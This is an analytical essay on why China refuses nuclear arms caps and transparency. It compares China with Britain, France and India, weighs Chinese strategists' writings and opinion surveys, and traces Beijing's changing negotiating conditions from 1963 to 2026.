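Moscow repeatedly wanted its treaties with Washington to take account of British and French missiles, but Britain and France refused. In September 1983 the French president, François Mitterrand, told the UN General Assembly that France would join nuclear talks only after the superpowers closed most of the gap between their arsenals and France's, the conventional imbalance in Europe shrank, and the race in missile defence and anti-submarine weapons stopped. Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain said it would review its position if the superpowers made very substantial cuts and Soviet defences did not improve.

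These terms closely resemble the ones Beijing sets today. Britain and France, both democracies, refused limits when they were the weaker nuclear powers, as China does now, which is strong evidence that weakness is enough to make a country refuse. No treaty has capped either arsenal. Britain did admit Soviet inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but they visited American cruise missile bases, not Britain's own submarine base.

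Britain and France's later actions fit the Chinese pattern less well. According to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' official brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, France had cut its arsenal by 2008 to fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum. It also dismantled its test site and the plants that made its plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. In 2015 President François Hollande disclosed that France had 54 air-launched missiles and three sets of 16 submarine-launched missiles. Britain retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998 and said it would keep fewer than 200 operational warheads. In 2010 it revealed that its whole stockpile would not exceed 225.

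Neither country waited for Washington and Moscow to cut their arsenals to its size. Chinese officials could reply that by then the superpowers had already made deep cuts and the Soviet threat had gone, but China still published no figures after those cuts. China has a better case on missile defence because, after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, its planners had to worry about American interceptors, unlike French planners.

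### Whether the American alliance made openness cheap

Britain had few nuclear secrets to keep from the United States, the strongest nuclear power. It leases its submarine missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and the two countries have planned nuclear strikes together since the late 1950s. Giles and colleagues conclude that this joint planning let Britain manage with 200 or fewer deployed warheads, because it knew what the Americans would attack.

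The alliance also meant that British and French weapons did not have to deter Moscow alone. Cold War strategists called such forces "second centers of decision". Hoell (2026) explains that an adversary facing two or more nuclear-armed allies might deter one of them but not all. If Moscow had learned something useful from a British disclosure, it would still have faced the American arsenal, whereas China has no comparable ally to protect it.

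France is harder for this argument to explain. It published the size of its arsenal even though it left NATO's military command in 1966, still takes no part in NATO's nuclear mission, and built its force largely because it doubted the American guarantee.

Submarines may explain British and French openness about warhead numbers better than the alliance does. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969, and France since 1972. Knowing how many warheads Britain owns doesn't help an enemy find the submarine. The total is more sensitive for a force of mobile missiles on land. An attacker that has found 20 launchers may risk a strike if it knows there are no others, but if there could be 25, five might survive to retaliate.

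Britain did not need a large force at sea. From 2010 its policy was to put no more than 40 warheads on each submarine. At about 100 kilotons each, 40 warheads would destroy the same area as fewer than nine one-megaton weapons, less than a quarter of the 40 that Glaser and Fetter use as a benchmark for unacceptable damage. Britain was still confident enough to publish its numbers. By that standard, China could publish its own well before it reached numerical parity, once its submarines were quiet enough.

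### What Britain and France stopped disclosing

In its March 2021 Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy, Britain abandoned a plan to cut its nuclear stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s and raised the ceiling to 260. It also stopped publishing how many warheads were operational and how many warheads and missiles its submarines carried. The government attributed the higher ceiling to a worsening security environment, including new technological and doctrinal threats.

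France followed on 2 March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron said at the Île Longue submarine base that he had ordered an increase in warheads. According to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, this was the first increase since 1992. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the existing arsenal at about 290 warheads. Macron did not say how many France would add. "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal," he said, as translated in Flatoff's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

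In the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), Macron justified the increase by citing rivals' better defences, new regional powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the chance that adversaries might act together. He said France did not need an arsenal as large as theirs. He also said that keeping the number secret would cut short speculation, although hiding a number usually encourages people to guess.

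Fayet (2026) suggests better reasons for secrecy in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*. It leaves an adversary in doubt and gives France more room to manoeuvre in any future arms control talks. Fayet also thinks secrecy has a drawback, because France could otherwise have kept a kind of moral superiority over more secretive states and pushed them towards openness.

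Neither Britain nor France had changed its form of government or its strategic traditions, but both disclosed less once their governments thought the threat had grown. This supports the power-asymmetry explanation. However, there is no public sign that British or French submarines had become easier to find, so neither country needed the secrecy to protect its ability to retaliate. Governments may hide numbers simply because doing so has few drawbacks and might help.

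Doubts about American protection could have contributed in France. Fayet describes growing questions about the US guarantee's credibility, and the British strategist Lawrence Freedman considers that guarantee the hardest part of America's role in Europe to replace. The timing fits Britain less well, because its nuclear ties with Washington were as close as ever in 2021.

France's new position also resembles China's. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces still promises "adequate" transparency about doctrine, organisation, capabilities and modernisation, but not about numbers. France remains much more open than China in other ways. It holds regular dialogues, describes its weapons in detail, and has offered some European partners visits to strategic sites and a part in nuclear exercises. Britain still publishes an overall warhead ceiling, which China has never done. But on disclosing warhead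 numbers, Western countries have recently moved towards China's practice, rather than China towards theirs.

### China as the stronger power

China has been well ahead of India in nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in May 1998. Its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the 1998 tests in a letter to Bill Clinton, complaining of a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962. SIPRI estimated that India had about 180 warheads in January 2025, less than a third of China's total. If China's demands on Washington reflect a principle about how nuclear powers should treat each other, Beijing should be willing to grant India much the same terms.

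China has avoided talks with India about the two countries' nuclear forces, though their foreign ministries have occasionally held consultations on disarmament. It argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state, and that such talks would legitimise India's arsenal. In June 1998 China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council to call on India and Pakistan to end their nuclear weapons programmes.

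The treaty is an obstacle, but other governments have worked around it. The United States voted for the same resolution, but over the next two years its deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, met India's Jaswant Singh 14 times to discuss India's nuclear weapons and the wider relationship.

A joint promise of no first use between China and India would be easier still. China already makes that promise to all countries, and India makes a similar one with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. China exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia in 1994 but has not done so with India. The pledge would place almost no new military limits on China, so its reluctance probably has more to do with status.

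China has also not acknowledged that it is vulnerable to Indian retaliation, although India's Agni-V missile can reach Beijing. American governments have treated China in much the same way. Strong powers apparently dislike admitting that weaker ones can deter them, whatever their own culture or regime. If so, a stronger China might behave more like the United States without becoming more willing to accept limits.

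China's refusal to give India its warhead numbers is weaker evidence, because Washington would learn them too. Notice of missile launches is a fairer test, since American satellites detect launches anyway. China has a notification agreement with Russia, and India has had one with Pakistan since 2005, but China and India have none with each other.

Beijing has been more flexible about conventional forces. In 1996 it agreed with India to avoid large exercises near their disputed border, limit the forces there and exchange data on them. The force limits did not take effect because the two sides never agreed where the line of control ran. In 2020 soldiers from both countries died in a clash on the border. Still, the agreement shows that China will discuss restraint with a weaker neighbour when this does not imply equal nuclear status.

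India's conduct makes China's secrecy look less unusual. India publishes its doctrine but not its warhead numbers, and it accepts no caps on its arsenal. It lets international inspectors into many civilian reactors but not its weapons facilities, much as China admits chemical weapons inspectors. Every January, India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities they have agreed not to attack, but the lists do not cover missiles or warheads. India has an elected government and a free press, so a state evidently does not need an insecure ruling party to keep its nuclear forces secret.

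### How far four countries can separate the explanations

| Country | Government | American nuclear protection | Missile submarine always at sea | Official warhead figures | Treaty cap on arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Elected | Yes | Since 1969 | Detailed until 2021; only an overall ceiling since | None |
| France | Elected | Yes, through NATO | Since 1972 | Published from 2008 until 2026 | None |
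| India | Elected | No | No | None | None |
| China | One-party | No | Only recently, and noisy | None | None |

None of the four countries has accepted a cap, so refusing limits seems to go with having a smaller arsenal. Disclosure varies more. The two countries that published figures had both American protection and submarines that were hard to find, while the two that published nothing had neither. Because the two advantages always appear together, the table cannot show which mattered more.

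The form of government could still matter. Britain and France, which published figures, are both democracies, and an elected parliament may be necessary for openness even though India shows that it is not sufficient. This can't be tested because no one-party state has both quiet submarines and a powerful nuclear ally.

India has a further reason for secrecy, because anything it told China about its forces would also help Pakistan, which has received Chinese help with its nuclear weapons. Nor are the cases independent of China's, since India builds its forces partly in response to China, and France now cites Chinese missile defences and China's ties with Russia.

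China is also ceasing to be a small nuclear power. Its arsenal is already more than twice the size of France's and is still growing. China may therefore have a great deal to gain by putting off a decision on limits until it is stronger. Britain and France had little to gain by waiting, because they settled for small forces and never expected to catch up with the superpowers.

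## Chinese writings, interviews and opinion surveys

Comparing China with other nuclear powers can show whether its refusals are unusual, but not why Chinese leaders make them. Chinese officials, officers and scholars have written a great deal about nuclear weapons, and some of them speak privately with foreigners. Their words are hard to interpret because the party censors what they publish, officials write partly for foreign readers, and the specialists whom foreigners meet may have little say in policy. A statement is usually better evidence when its author had a reason not to make it.

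### Li Bin on challenges and threats

Li Bin, a physicist who joined China's delegation to the test ban negotiations in 1996, thinks Chinese and American specialists disagree partly because they look for different dangers. Li makes this argument in the introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese authors.

American analysts usually look for threats, meaning enemies, and judge them by their capabilities and intentions. Chinese analysts look for challenges, meaning situations that could harm China. A challenge can start inside China and need not be military. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security from attack. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015) suggests that this broad idea of security explains why China kept its nuclear weapons on low alert. A higher alert level might have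 strengthened deterrence, but it would also have made an accidental launch more likely.

The most important challenge for arms control is "technical lagging", when another country masters a military technology that China has not. Many Chinese believe that a backward country invites attack, a lesson they draw from the First Opium War, which began in 1839. China therefore studies weapons it may never deploy. It worked out how to make a neutron bomb, which is designed to kill more by radiation than by blast, but decided not to deploy it because a battlefield weapon did not fit a policy of no first use. After the United States launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, China started a national programme to catch up in high technology, partly to follow American work on missile defence.

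Li uses this idea to explain why talks on missile defence go badly. Chinese experts worry that American interceptors could stop China's retaliation and that American research could produce a breakthrough China does not understand. The two sides have discussed the first worry for decades but almost never the second. If Li is right, a treaty capping the number of interceptors would not fully reassure China, because the research would continue.

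Fear of falling behind isn't unique to China, though. The United States set up the defence research agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik surprised it. Li also traces the Chinese fear to a long period of weakness, so it could persist even if China reached parity in warheads, but fade if China came to lead in technology.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of deterrence. American strategists distinguish deterrence, which stops an enemy from acting, from compellence, which forces an enemy to act or give way. The usual Chinese translation of deterrence, *weishe*, covers both. Li gives the example of a country that seizes territory with conventional forces, then threatens to use nuclear weapons if the victim tries to take it back. The threat alone looks like deterrence, but together with the invasion it is coercion. Chinese officials are thinking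 of such cases when they criticise deterrence that relies on first use. According to the UK government's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, the different definition is also why China hesitated before gradually accepting the concept of nuclear deterrence.

"Arms race" also has two meanings. It can mean that countries build weapons because they fear each other's, or that they are competing to dominate the world. Li explains that when China promises never to join an arms race, it means the competition for dominance. China can therefore build more missiles in response to American defences without breaking the promise, so a foreigner who takes it as a promise to keep the arsenal small will feel deceived.

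Li's account has been a poor guide to the size of the arsenal. In 2015 Li wrote that China was comfortable with a small force and might respond to American defences with a moderate increase. Scholars put the stockpile at about 240 warheads in 2011 and 350 in 2020, and it is now about 620. Either China's leaders were less committed than its specialists to the tradition Li described, or the leaders changed their minds.

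### Two schools of strategic stability

Li noted in 2015 that many Chinese used "strategic stability" to mean political trust and respect between countries, while some technical experts had adopted the Western definition. In the later Brookings essay, Li described these groups as two schools.

The holistic school, which Li associates with Men Honghua of Tongji University in Shanghai, treats stability as the product of many factors, of which nuclear weapons are only one. It has wide influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. The reductionist school, which includes Li and the military scholar Lu Yin, keeps to the original Western definition, limited to first strikes and arms races. Li concedes that its academic influence is narrower.

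Reductionists often take part in nuclear dialogues with foreigners, so Americans who attend these meetings may overestimate how far Chinese concepts have converged with Western ones. A Chinese diplomat from the holistic school might agree completely with an American about first strikes and still consider the relationship unstable because of disputes over Taiwan and export controls.

The largest recent survey of Chinese texts mostly reflects the reductionist view. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, examined about four dozen Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022. They chose texts to show the range of opinion, not to form a representative sample. The texts include official statements, military reference books, and articles by officers, civilian scholars and recent doctoral students. Most of these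 authors use the narrow definition of stability and borrow heavily from Western theory.

Like Li, the authors describe China's relationship with the United States as asymmetric strategic stability. Most of them think that China, as a "medium" nuclear power, does not need parity with the United States as long as neither country can prevent the other from retaliating. The stronger country has to cooperate by not undermining the weaker one's ability to retaliate. Otherwise, the weaker country must build more weapons.

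Many of these writers thought this balance was already eroding. They worried about missile defence, precise conventional weapons, and attacks on Chinese forces through space or computer networks. They proposed that China acquire more warheads, more varied delivery systems, and better missile defences, space weapons and cyber weapons. A persistent minority asked whether no first use would always be enough, although Chinese experts say the vast majority of scholars and policymakers still support it.

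Some Chinese scholars are closer to Western practice than their government is. In 2019 Zou Zhibo and Liu Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote that arms-race stability requires countries to develop weapons in a "limited and transparent" way, and that crisis stability depends on communication channels set up in advance. Chinese specialists therefore know the arguments for disclosure and hotlines, and some accept them, so unfamiliarity with these arguments does not explain Beijing's reluctance.

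None of the texts called for China to match the American arsenal, but censorship weakens this evidence. Suppose that one in ten Chinese specialists favoured matching it and all of them felt free to say so in print. The chance of finding no such text in a random sample of 48 would be 0.9 to the power of 48, or 0.6 per cent. If only one in ten of those specialists dared to publish the opinion, the chance would be 0.99 to the power of 48, or 62 per cent. These numbers are invented, but censorship is a real concern because the government has long said that it does not seek parity.

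### Military texts and the 2025 white paper

Chinese military academies publish successive editions of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy*. Thirty-five military scholars wrote the 2013 edition for the Academy of Military Sciences. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2015), they gave nuclear weapons a very limited role and repeated that China would not use them against countries that have none.

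The same scholars wrote of a "nuclear struggle" in which the United States is China's main opponent. The Jamestown Foundation, in its analysis of the book, lists growing pressure to join arms control talks as one of China's nuclear problems, because such talks could limit China's modernisation. On this view, negotiations are part of the struggle, and rivals use treaties to hold China back. American officials did use arms control that way against Moscow, so the suspicion has a basis. It would not necessarily disappear if China reached nuclear parity with the United States, since equally armed rivals can also try to gain an advantage through a treaty.

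Textbooks show what the armed forces teach their officers and what military scholars debate, but they are not orders, and different academies publish different editions. The November 2025 white paper carries the government's authority. The University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* notes that it was China's first statement on nuclear policy since its rapid build-up became public. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but finds that it gives only a limited explanation for the build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks detailed transparency was never likely.

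Beijing says in the white paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires, but does not say what that level is or why it has risen. It lists the abilities it is improving, which include early warning, survivability, rapid response and getting missiles through defences. All of these would make retaliation more certain, as one would expect from a country that fears a first strike. They would also help a country that wanted to frighten its rivals, so the list does not establish China's motive.

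The passage on risk reduction is more informative. In it, China's State Council Information Office says that no single set of measures for reducing nuclear risk suits every country, and that it is hypocritical to create crises while asking others to help reduce the danger. The office wants nuclear powers to focus on preventing crises and to give up deterrence based on first use. These positions express the holistic view of stability, and none of them depends on China being weaker.

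Beijing also objects to extended deterrence (protecting allies with one's own nuclear weapons) and wants the United States to stop developing global missile defences and stationing missiles in Asia. Washington is very unlikely to agree to all of this. Governments sometimes set conditions because they expect a refusal, as Kissinger did when he asked Moscow for on-site inspections. The white paper may therefore be better evidence of how Beijing wants other countries to see the dispute than of the terms it would accept in private.

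### Wu Riqiang's advice to Beijing

In November 2021, the journal of the China Foreign Affairs University published Wu's history of Soviet arms control. Wu ended it by advising the Chinese government to prepare for some form of arms control, which Wu thought China might soon be unable to avoid.

Wu first advises China to become much more open and to consider publishing the approximate number of its warheads, the names of all its nuclear missiles, and most of its tests of strategic missiles. Wu calls this "strategic transparency and tactical ambiguity". China generally need not hide which units it has or what a weapon is for, but it should keep technical details and operating procedures secret. The departments responsible for publicity, secrecy, intelligence and operations should agree on common rules for classifying information. Wu believes China's present secrecy damages its image, causes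 needless suspicion and to some extent weakens deterrence.

Wu also wants more dialogue in which China and the United States compare their military doctrines, nuclear policies, ideas about escalation and assessments of each other's weapons. The talks would take place between governments, between scholars, and in mixed meetings that officials attend in a private capacity.

Second, Wu recommends that China design its own arms control proposals before anyone presses it to negotiate. This would help it fit its new weapons to a future treaty and give it an advantage in the talks. The proposals should cover missile defence, non-nuclear strategic weapons, shorter-range nuclear weapons, stored warheads, new kinds of delivery systems, and launch notifications.

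China would also need its own methods of verification. Wu rejects the on-site inspections in American and Russian treaties because China's deterrent relies on hiding and moving its weapons, and inspectors would undermine it. Those treaties also count deployed warheads, and China has close to none by that rule because it stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Wu suggests that, as a first step, Chinese observers watch American and Russian inspections if the host country allows it. New START has since expired, so China has lost that opportunity for now.

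Finally, Wu urges China to keep its nuclear tradition, which Wu describes as a small force, low peacetime readiness and a belief that nuclear weapons are "paper tigers" whose real use is to resist blackmail. But Wu argues that China should stop fearing arms control and treat it as another way to pursue national interests.

Wu's advice on openness fits the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. An attacker would learn little about where to aim from an approximate total, while an inspection could reveal a missile's position. Wu does not object to verification in general, and thinks good transparency and verification measures matter more than particular cuts in weapons. An inspection designed to reveal less, such as monitoring a single production facility under the 1987 treaty, might address Wu's objection.

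Five years later Beijing still does not publish its total number of warheads, and American officials believe it is moving away from low readiness. Wu's article is therefore poor evidence of what the government intended. But it shows that in 2021 the party let a Chinese scholar publicly recommend disclosing the number.

### Which arguments would survive parity

The table sorts the main Chinese arguments by what would have to change before they lost their force.

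| Argument | Source | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The largest arsenals must shrink first | China's State Council Information Office | Parity in warhead numbers |
| A small force needs secrecy | Li | Parity in ability to retaliate |
| Missile defence endangers China's retaliation | Most Chinese sources | Parity in ability to retaliate, or limits on defences |
| Inspectors would expose hidden missiles | Wu | Less reliance on concealment, or less revealing inspections |
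| Falling behind in technology invites attack | Li and Zhao | Parity or a lead in technology |
| Arms control is a way to hold China back | Jamestown Foundation, on the 2013 textbook | A treaty that also restrains the United States |
| Each country should decide what to disclose, and intentions matter most | China's State Council Information Office | No form of parity |
| Rivals must stop creating crises before asking for risk reduction | China's State Council Information Office | Better political relations |

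China's arguments against caps depend mostly on its weakness, those against transparency depend on it partly, and those against risk reduction depend on it little. If Chinese officials mean what they say, a stronger China should accept caps first, as the Soviet Union did.

Beijing may not be sincere about all the reasons it gives for nuclear secrecy. In 2015 Li reported two traditional defences, that a small force needs secrecy and that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. Ten years later, after the arsenal had more than doubled, Beijing used only the second in the white paper's passage on transparency. A government that wanted secrecy for other reasons would drop an argument once it stopped being convincing and keep the ones that still worked. One such change does not prove that Beijing did this, but it is a reason not to assume that it will become more open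 when its stated objections no longer apply.

### Tong Zhao's account of policy under Xi

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) argues that politics now shapes Chinese nuclear policy more than military calculation does. Zhao, who used to work in Beijing and now works for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, draws on leaders' speeches, party documents, military textbooks, newspaper editorials and private conversations with Chinese specialists.

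Zhao separates nuclear stability, the narrow Western idea, from political stability. He thinks China's specialists largely accepted the Western idea, but its political leaders never did. For those leaders, a stable relationship means above all that Washington accepts the party's rule, coexists peacefully with China and respects its "core interests", which officials now define to include security, territory and economic development. Xi treats nuclear stability mainly as a way to achieve political stability.

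Much of Zhao's evidence concerns Xi's personal role. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word that earlier leaders had rarely used to describe it. He raised its rank within the armed forces at the end of 2015, and in 2018 he told naval officers that sea-based nuclear forces had to develop massively. In March 2021 he ordered the military to "accelerate" the building of strategic deterrent systems. That word had not appeared in the party's proposals for the five-year plan a few months earlier, and Zhao links the change to the rapid decline in relations with the West.

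Specialists lost influence over the same period. In the early decades, nuclear scientists could speak directly to the leaders, and Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both told the armed forces to keep the arsenal modest. Around 2016, Chinese experts had a small debate about whether to expand it, but Xi's preference made the debate irrelevant. Some senior civilians doubted that China should build so many missile silos, especially for missiles with several warheads, but the military prevailed and the critics stopped voicing their doubts.

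Many Chinese nuclear experts learned about the build-up only when foreign researchers revealed it. Some general security specialists dismissed the evidence of three new silo fields as Western disinformation. Beijing was keeping secrets from its own people, as General Ogarkov was when he asked the Americans to put away their map. Armies also restrict information for ordinary reasons, but a wish to hide targets from the United States cannot explain why Beijing left its own advisers to learn of the silos from foreigners.

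The power-asymmetry explanation also fits poorly with how China's secrecy has changed. In 2015 Li wrote that China was becoming more open about its nuclear forces as its society did, and that the government tolerated more leaks on social media. Zhao describes stricter secrecy since then. China's arsenal grew over the same years, so secrecy should have eased if weakness were its main cause. A defender of the explanation could reply that China felt more threatened while its new forces were unfinished.

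Zhao also warns against taking military slogans at face value. Since 2017 China's missile force has talked much more about fighting and winning wars, but Zhao finds almost no expert discussion of what a strategy of fighting nuclear wars would involve. Officers may only be repeating Xi's general calls for combat readiness to show loyalty, though foreigners might conclude that China has adopted such a strategy.

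### Why Beijing might expect a larger arsenal to win acceptance

According to Zhao, Xi expected Washington to become more hostile as China caught up, whatever policies China adopted. In this view, visible strength might help where good intentions would not, because the United States would stop trying to contain China and learn to live with it if it concluded that China's rise was unstoppable. Chinese military writers call this role for the missile force "strategic counterbalance". Zhao cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a source close to Xi said that an inferior nuclear force would only bring more American pressure.

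Zhao finds a precedent in 1964. Mao could have delayed China's first nuclear test until the country was closer to having usable weapons, which would have shortened the period when enemies knew of the programme but had little to fear from it. He tested early because he wanted to frighten them sooner. Many Chinese experts see a more recent example in Ukraine, where they believe Russian nuclear threats limited NATO's help.

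Zhao doubts that this will work. Soviet nuclear weapons did not protect Moscow from economic sanctions or political pressure, and Chinese officials have never explained how more warheads would end American export controls or criticism of China's human rights record. Planners cannot estimate how many weapons they need to win respect, as they can for retaliation, so they have no obvious point at which to stop. Even so, Zhao finds no evidence in leaders' statements that China aims for numerical parity. Xi and his generals have spoken of an "asymmetric" counterbalance.

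Beijing wants to settle political relations first because it now fears political threats more than nuclear escalation. Its leaders suspect that Washington wants to overthrow the party, so they see little point in making the rivalry safer. Zhao thinks this precondition has backfired, since China's refusal to discuss nuclear weapons has made Washington more determined to build its own. Beijing has also not explained what respect for its core interests would require, or what it would offer in return. Even if it did, no American president could bind Congress or a successor to respect those interests.

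Zhao nevertheless agrees that China and the United States can no longer easily separate nuclear weapons from politics, as Washington and Moscow once did. Chinese censorship leaves the two societies believing different facts. Most of the Chinese security experts Zhao talked to, for example, seemed to believe that the United States conducts illegal biological weapons research in Ukraine. Leaders who rely on the same controlled information may sincerely see American reassurance as a trick. Zhao therefore recommends that the two governments address these differences in belief and discuss general principles of behaviour, while also holding a dialogue on strategic security.

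### Objections to Zhao's account

Zhao gives four reasons for doubting that American weapons caused the build-up. American forces improved gradually, and China did not expand its arsenal much after earlier shocks such as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Silos are an expensive answer to missile defence. Just before foreigners discovered the silos, senior Chinese experts were saying that the deterrent was still largely credible. When the news came out, Chinese state media called the silos windmills, although Beijing could have blamed the United States.

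Each point has a reply. Gradual improvements can be dangerous to a force if few of its weapons would survive an attack, and Li argues that as American sensors improved, hiding the number of weapons was no longer enough to protect them. Zhao himself grants that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming first strike. Chinese experts also had a reason to call the deterrent credible even if they doubted it, because expressing doubt would have weakened it. As for the windmills, a country that feels vulnerable may well hide new missiles until they are ready, and Zhao concedes that denial helped Beijing buy time.

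The evidence about Xi's motives is also indirect. Some of his early remarks come from a 2014 article by a professor at a missile force college, and the newspaper's source is anonymous. Nobody can check Zhao's private conversations. Specialists who tell him they were shut out are believable, because the admission is embarrassing, but if they were shut out, they cannot know why the leaders decided as they did.

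A political motive is also hard to disprove, since almost any new weapon might impress a rival. It would help to know whether China spends more on forces that foreigners can easily see or on forces that are hard to find. Li's rival account, in which a larger arsenal restores China's ability to retaliate, is easier to test. However, Li was writing for an American audience and had reason to present Chinese motives as defensive. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Zhao accepts that some of the new weapons make retaliation more secure and thinks others mainly display power.

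Li's and Zhao's views lead to different expectations about parity. If Li is right, China should become easier to negotiate with once it can be sure of retaliating. If Zhao is right, a China with a secure second strike would still hold out for political acceptance. And if Washington became friendlier, Beijing might attribute the change to its missiles and build more of them.

### What opinion surveys add

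Public opinion could matter if Chinese leaders feared a nationalist reaction to arms limits, and surveys show that the public favours military strength. Weiss, an American political scientist, compared five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found their attitudes more hawkish than dovish. Younger people may be more hawkish than their elders, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still. If the elites in these surveys resemble the people who advise the leadership, neither those advisers nor the public are likely to press for restraint.

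*Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues) reports a survey that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center carried out between April and June 2025. Respondents were confident of China's status as a global power and overwhelmingly wanted it to lead, but disagreed about whether it should share leadership or dominate. In China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), 63 per cent of respondents approved of higher military spending if South Korea built nuclear weapons, and the same share approved of a diplomatic protest. Higher spending had 66 per cent approval if Japan changed its constitution to allow offensive military action.

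These answers fit all three explanations of Chinese policy. People in a weak country, a militarist culture or a country with nervous rulers might all want a stronger army when a neighbour arms itself. Some respondents may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. Even honest answers depend on what people have been able to read. Zhao writes, for example, that the vast majority of Chinese genuinely believe that Western governments invented the reports of forced labour in Xinjiang.

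Surveys are more useful for judging whether public opinion limits what leaders can do. On nuclear weapons, it probably does not limit them much. Beijing began building the silo fields without telling its citizens, so the public could not have demanded them, and Zhao thinks the public has mostly followed Xi's lead even on Taiwan. A leader who decided to publish a warhead total could present it as a sign of national confidence. Foreign inspectors would be harder to explain to people who have heard for years that the United States uses arms control to keep China down.

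## China's negotiating record from 1963 to 2026

Chinese officials and scholars give many reasons for refusing limits and transparency, some of which may be excuses. China's decisions over six decades about which treaties to sign, which visitors to admit and which talks to abandon are harder to fake. Since 1982 Beijing has changed its conditions for joining nuclear reductions at least four times, while the American lead in warheads has fallen from about 100 to one to about six to one. China's willingness to meet American nuclear scientists and officials has also risen and fallen, but these changes have not followed the military balance.

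### Why China refused the 1963 test ban

Wu recounts that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into the partial test ban of 1963 to keep it from developing a bomb. China refused, and in October 1964 it carried out its first nuclear test, in the atmosphere, which the treaty would have forbidden. Washington had also studied ways to attack the Chinese nuclear programme, some of them jointly with Moscow. Beijing called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", and it was right that the treaty was partly aimed at China.

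Any government so close to having a bomb would have had reason to refuse the 1963 test ban treaty. France, which had already tested a bomb, did not sign either. The power-asymmetry explanation accounts for China's refusal without reference to Chinese culture or party rule.

Weakness explains China's hostility to later treaties less well. Beijing dismissed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as "sham disarmament", although they placed no limits on China. The resulting ABM Treaty even made it easier for a few Chinese missiles to get through, so China should have welcomed it on military grounds. As late as 1978, Beijing called the Non-Proliferation Treaty a conspiracy to preserve the superpowers' monopoly. Wu thinks Chinese officials had learned from the test ban talks to expect the superpowers to finish their own tests and then write treaties to stop everyone else's.

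This attitude softened after Deng Xiaoping began economic reforms in the late 1970s, because the reforms depended on foreign trade and peace abroad. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. By then it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,050. China gave up little by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. When its attitude began to change, China was as badly outnumbered in nuclear weapons as ever, so a shift in the nuclear balance cannot have caused the change.

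### Changing conditions for joining reductions

In the 1980s China stopped rejecting reductions outright and began to set conditions for other countries to meet first. In 1982 it said it would join in reductions after the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half. In 1988, a few months after the superpowers agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, China asked for further "drastic reductions".

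Beijing had a longer list in 1995. It wanted cuts "far beyond" those under discussion, an end to missile defences and tactical nuclear weapons (short-range weapons meant for the battlefield), and a joint promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In the 2000s it dropped the list and said it would join "when the conditions are ripe", without explaining what would make them ripe.

China's most precise offer came in July 2020. The first Trump administration was trying to embarrass China into three-way talks, and American officials had just put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs at a meeting with Russia in Vienna. Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, replied that China would gladly join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but said he knew this would not happen. The cut would have eliminated about nine in ten American warheads.

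On 16 October 2026, the Foreign Ministry again refused to join disarmament talks. According to *特朗普稱正與中俄磋商無核化問題，中國外交部回應* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's forces were in a different class from those of the United States and Russia, so asking China to take part at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

| Year | China's position | US warheads | Chinese warheads | US warheads per Chinese warhead |
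|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Rejects the test ban | 28,100 | 0 | – |
| 1982 | Superpowers must halt testing, production and deployment, and cut by half | 22,900 | 220 | about 100 |
| 1988 | Further "drastic reductions" | 23,200 | 240 | about 100 |
| 1995 | Cuts "far beyond" current plans; no missile defences or tactical weapons; joint no first use | 10,900 | 230 | 47 |
| 2005 | "When the conditions are ripe" | 8,400 | 235 | 36 |
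| 2020 | United States must come down to China's level | 3,750 | 350 | 11 |
| 2026 | Not "at this stage" | 3,700 | 620 | 6 |

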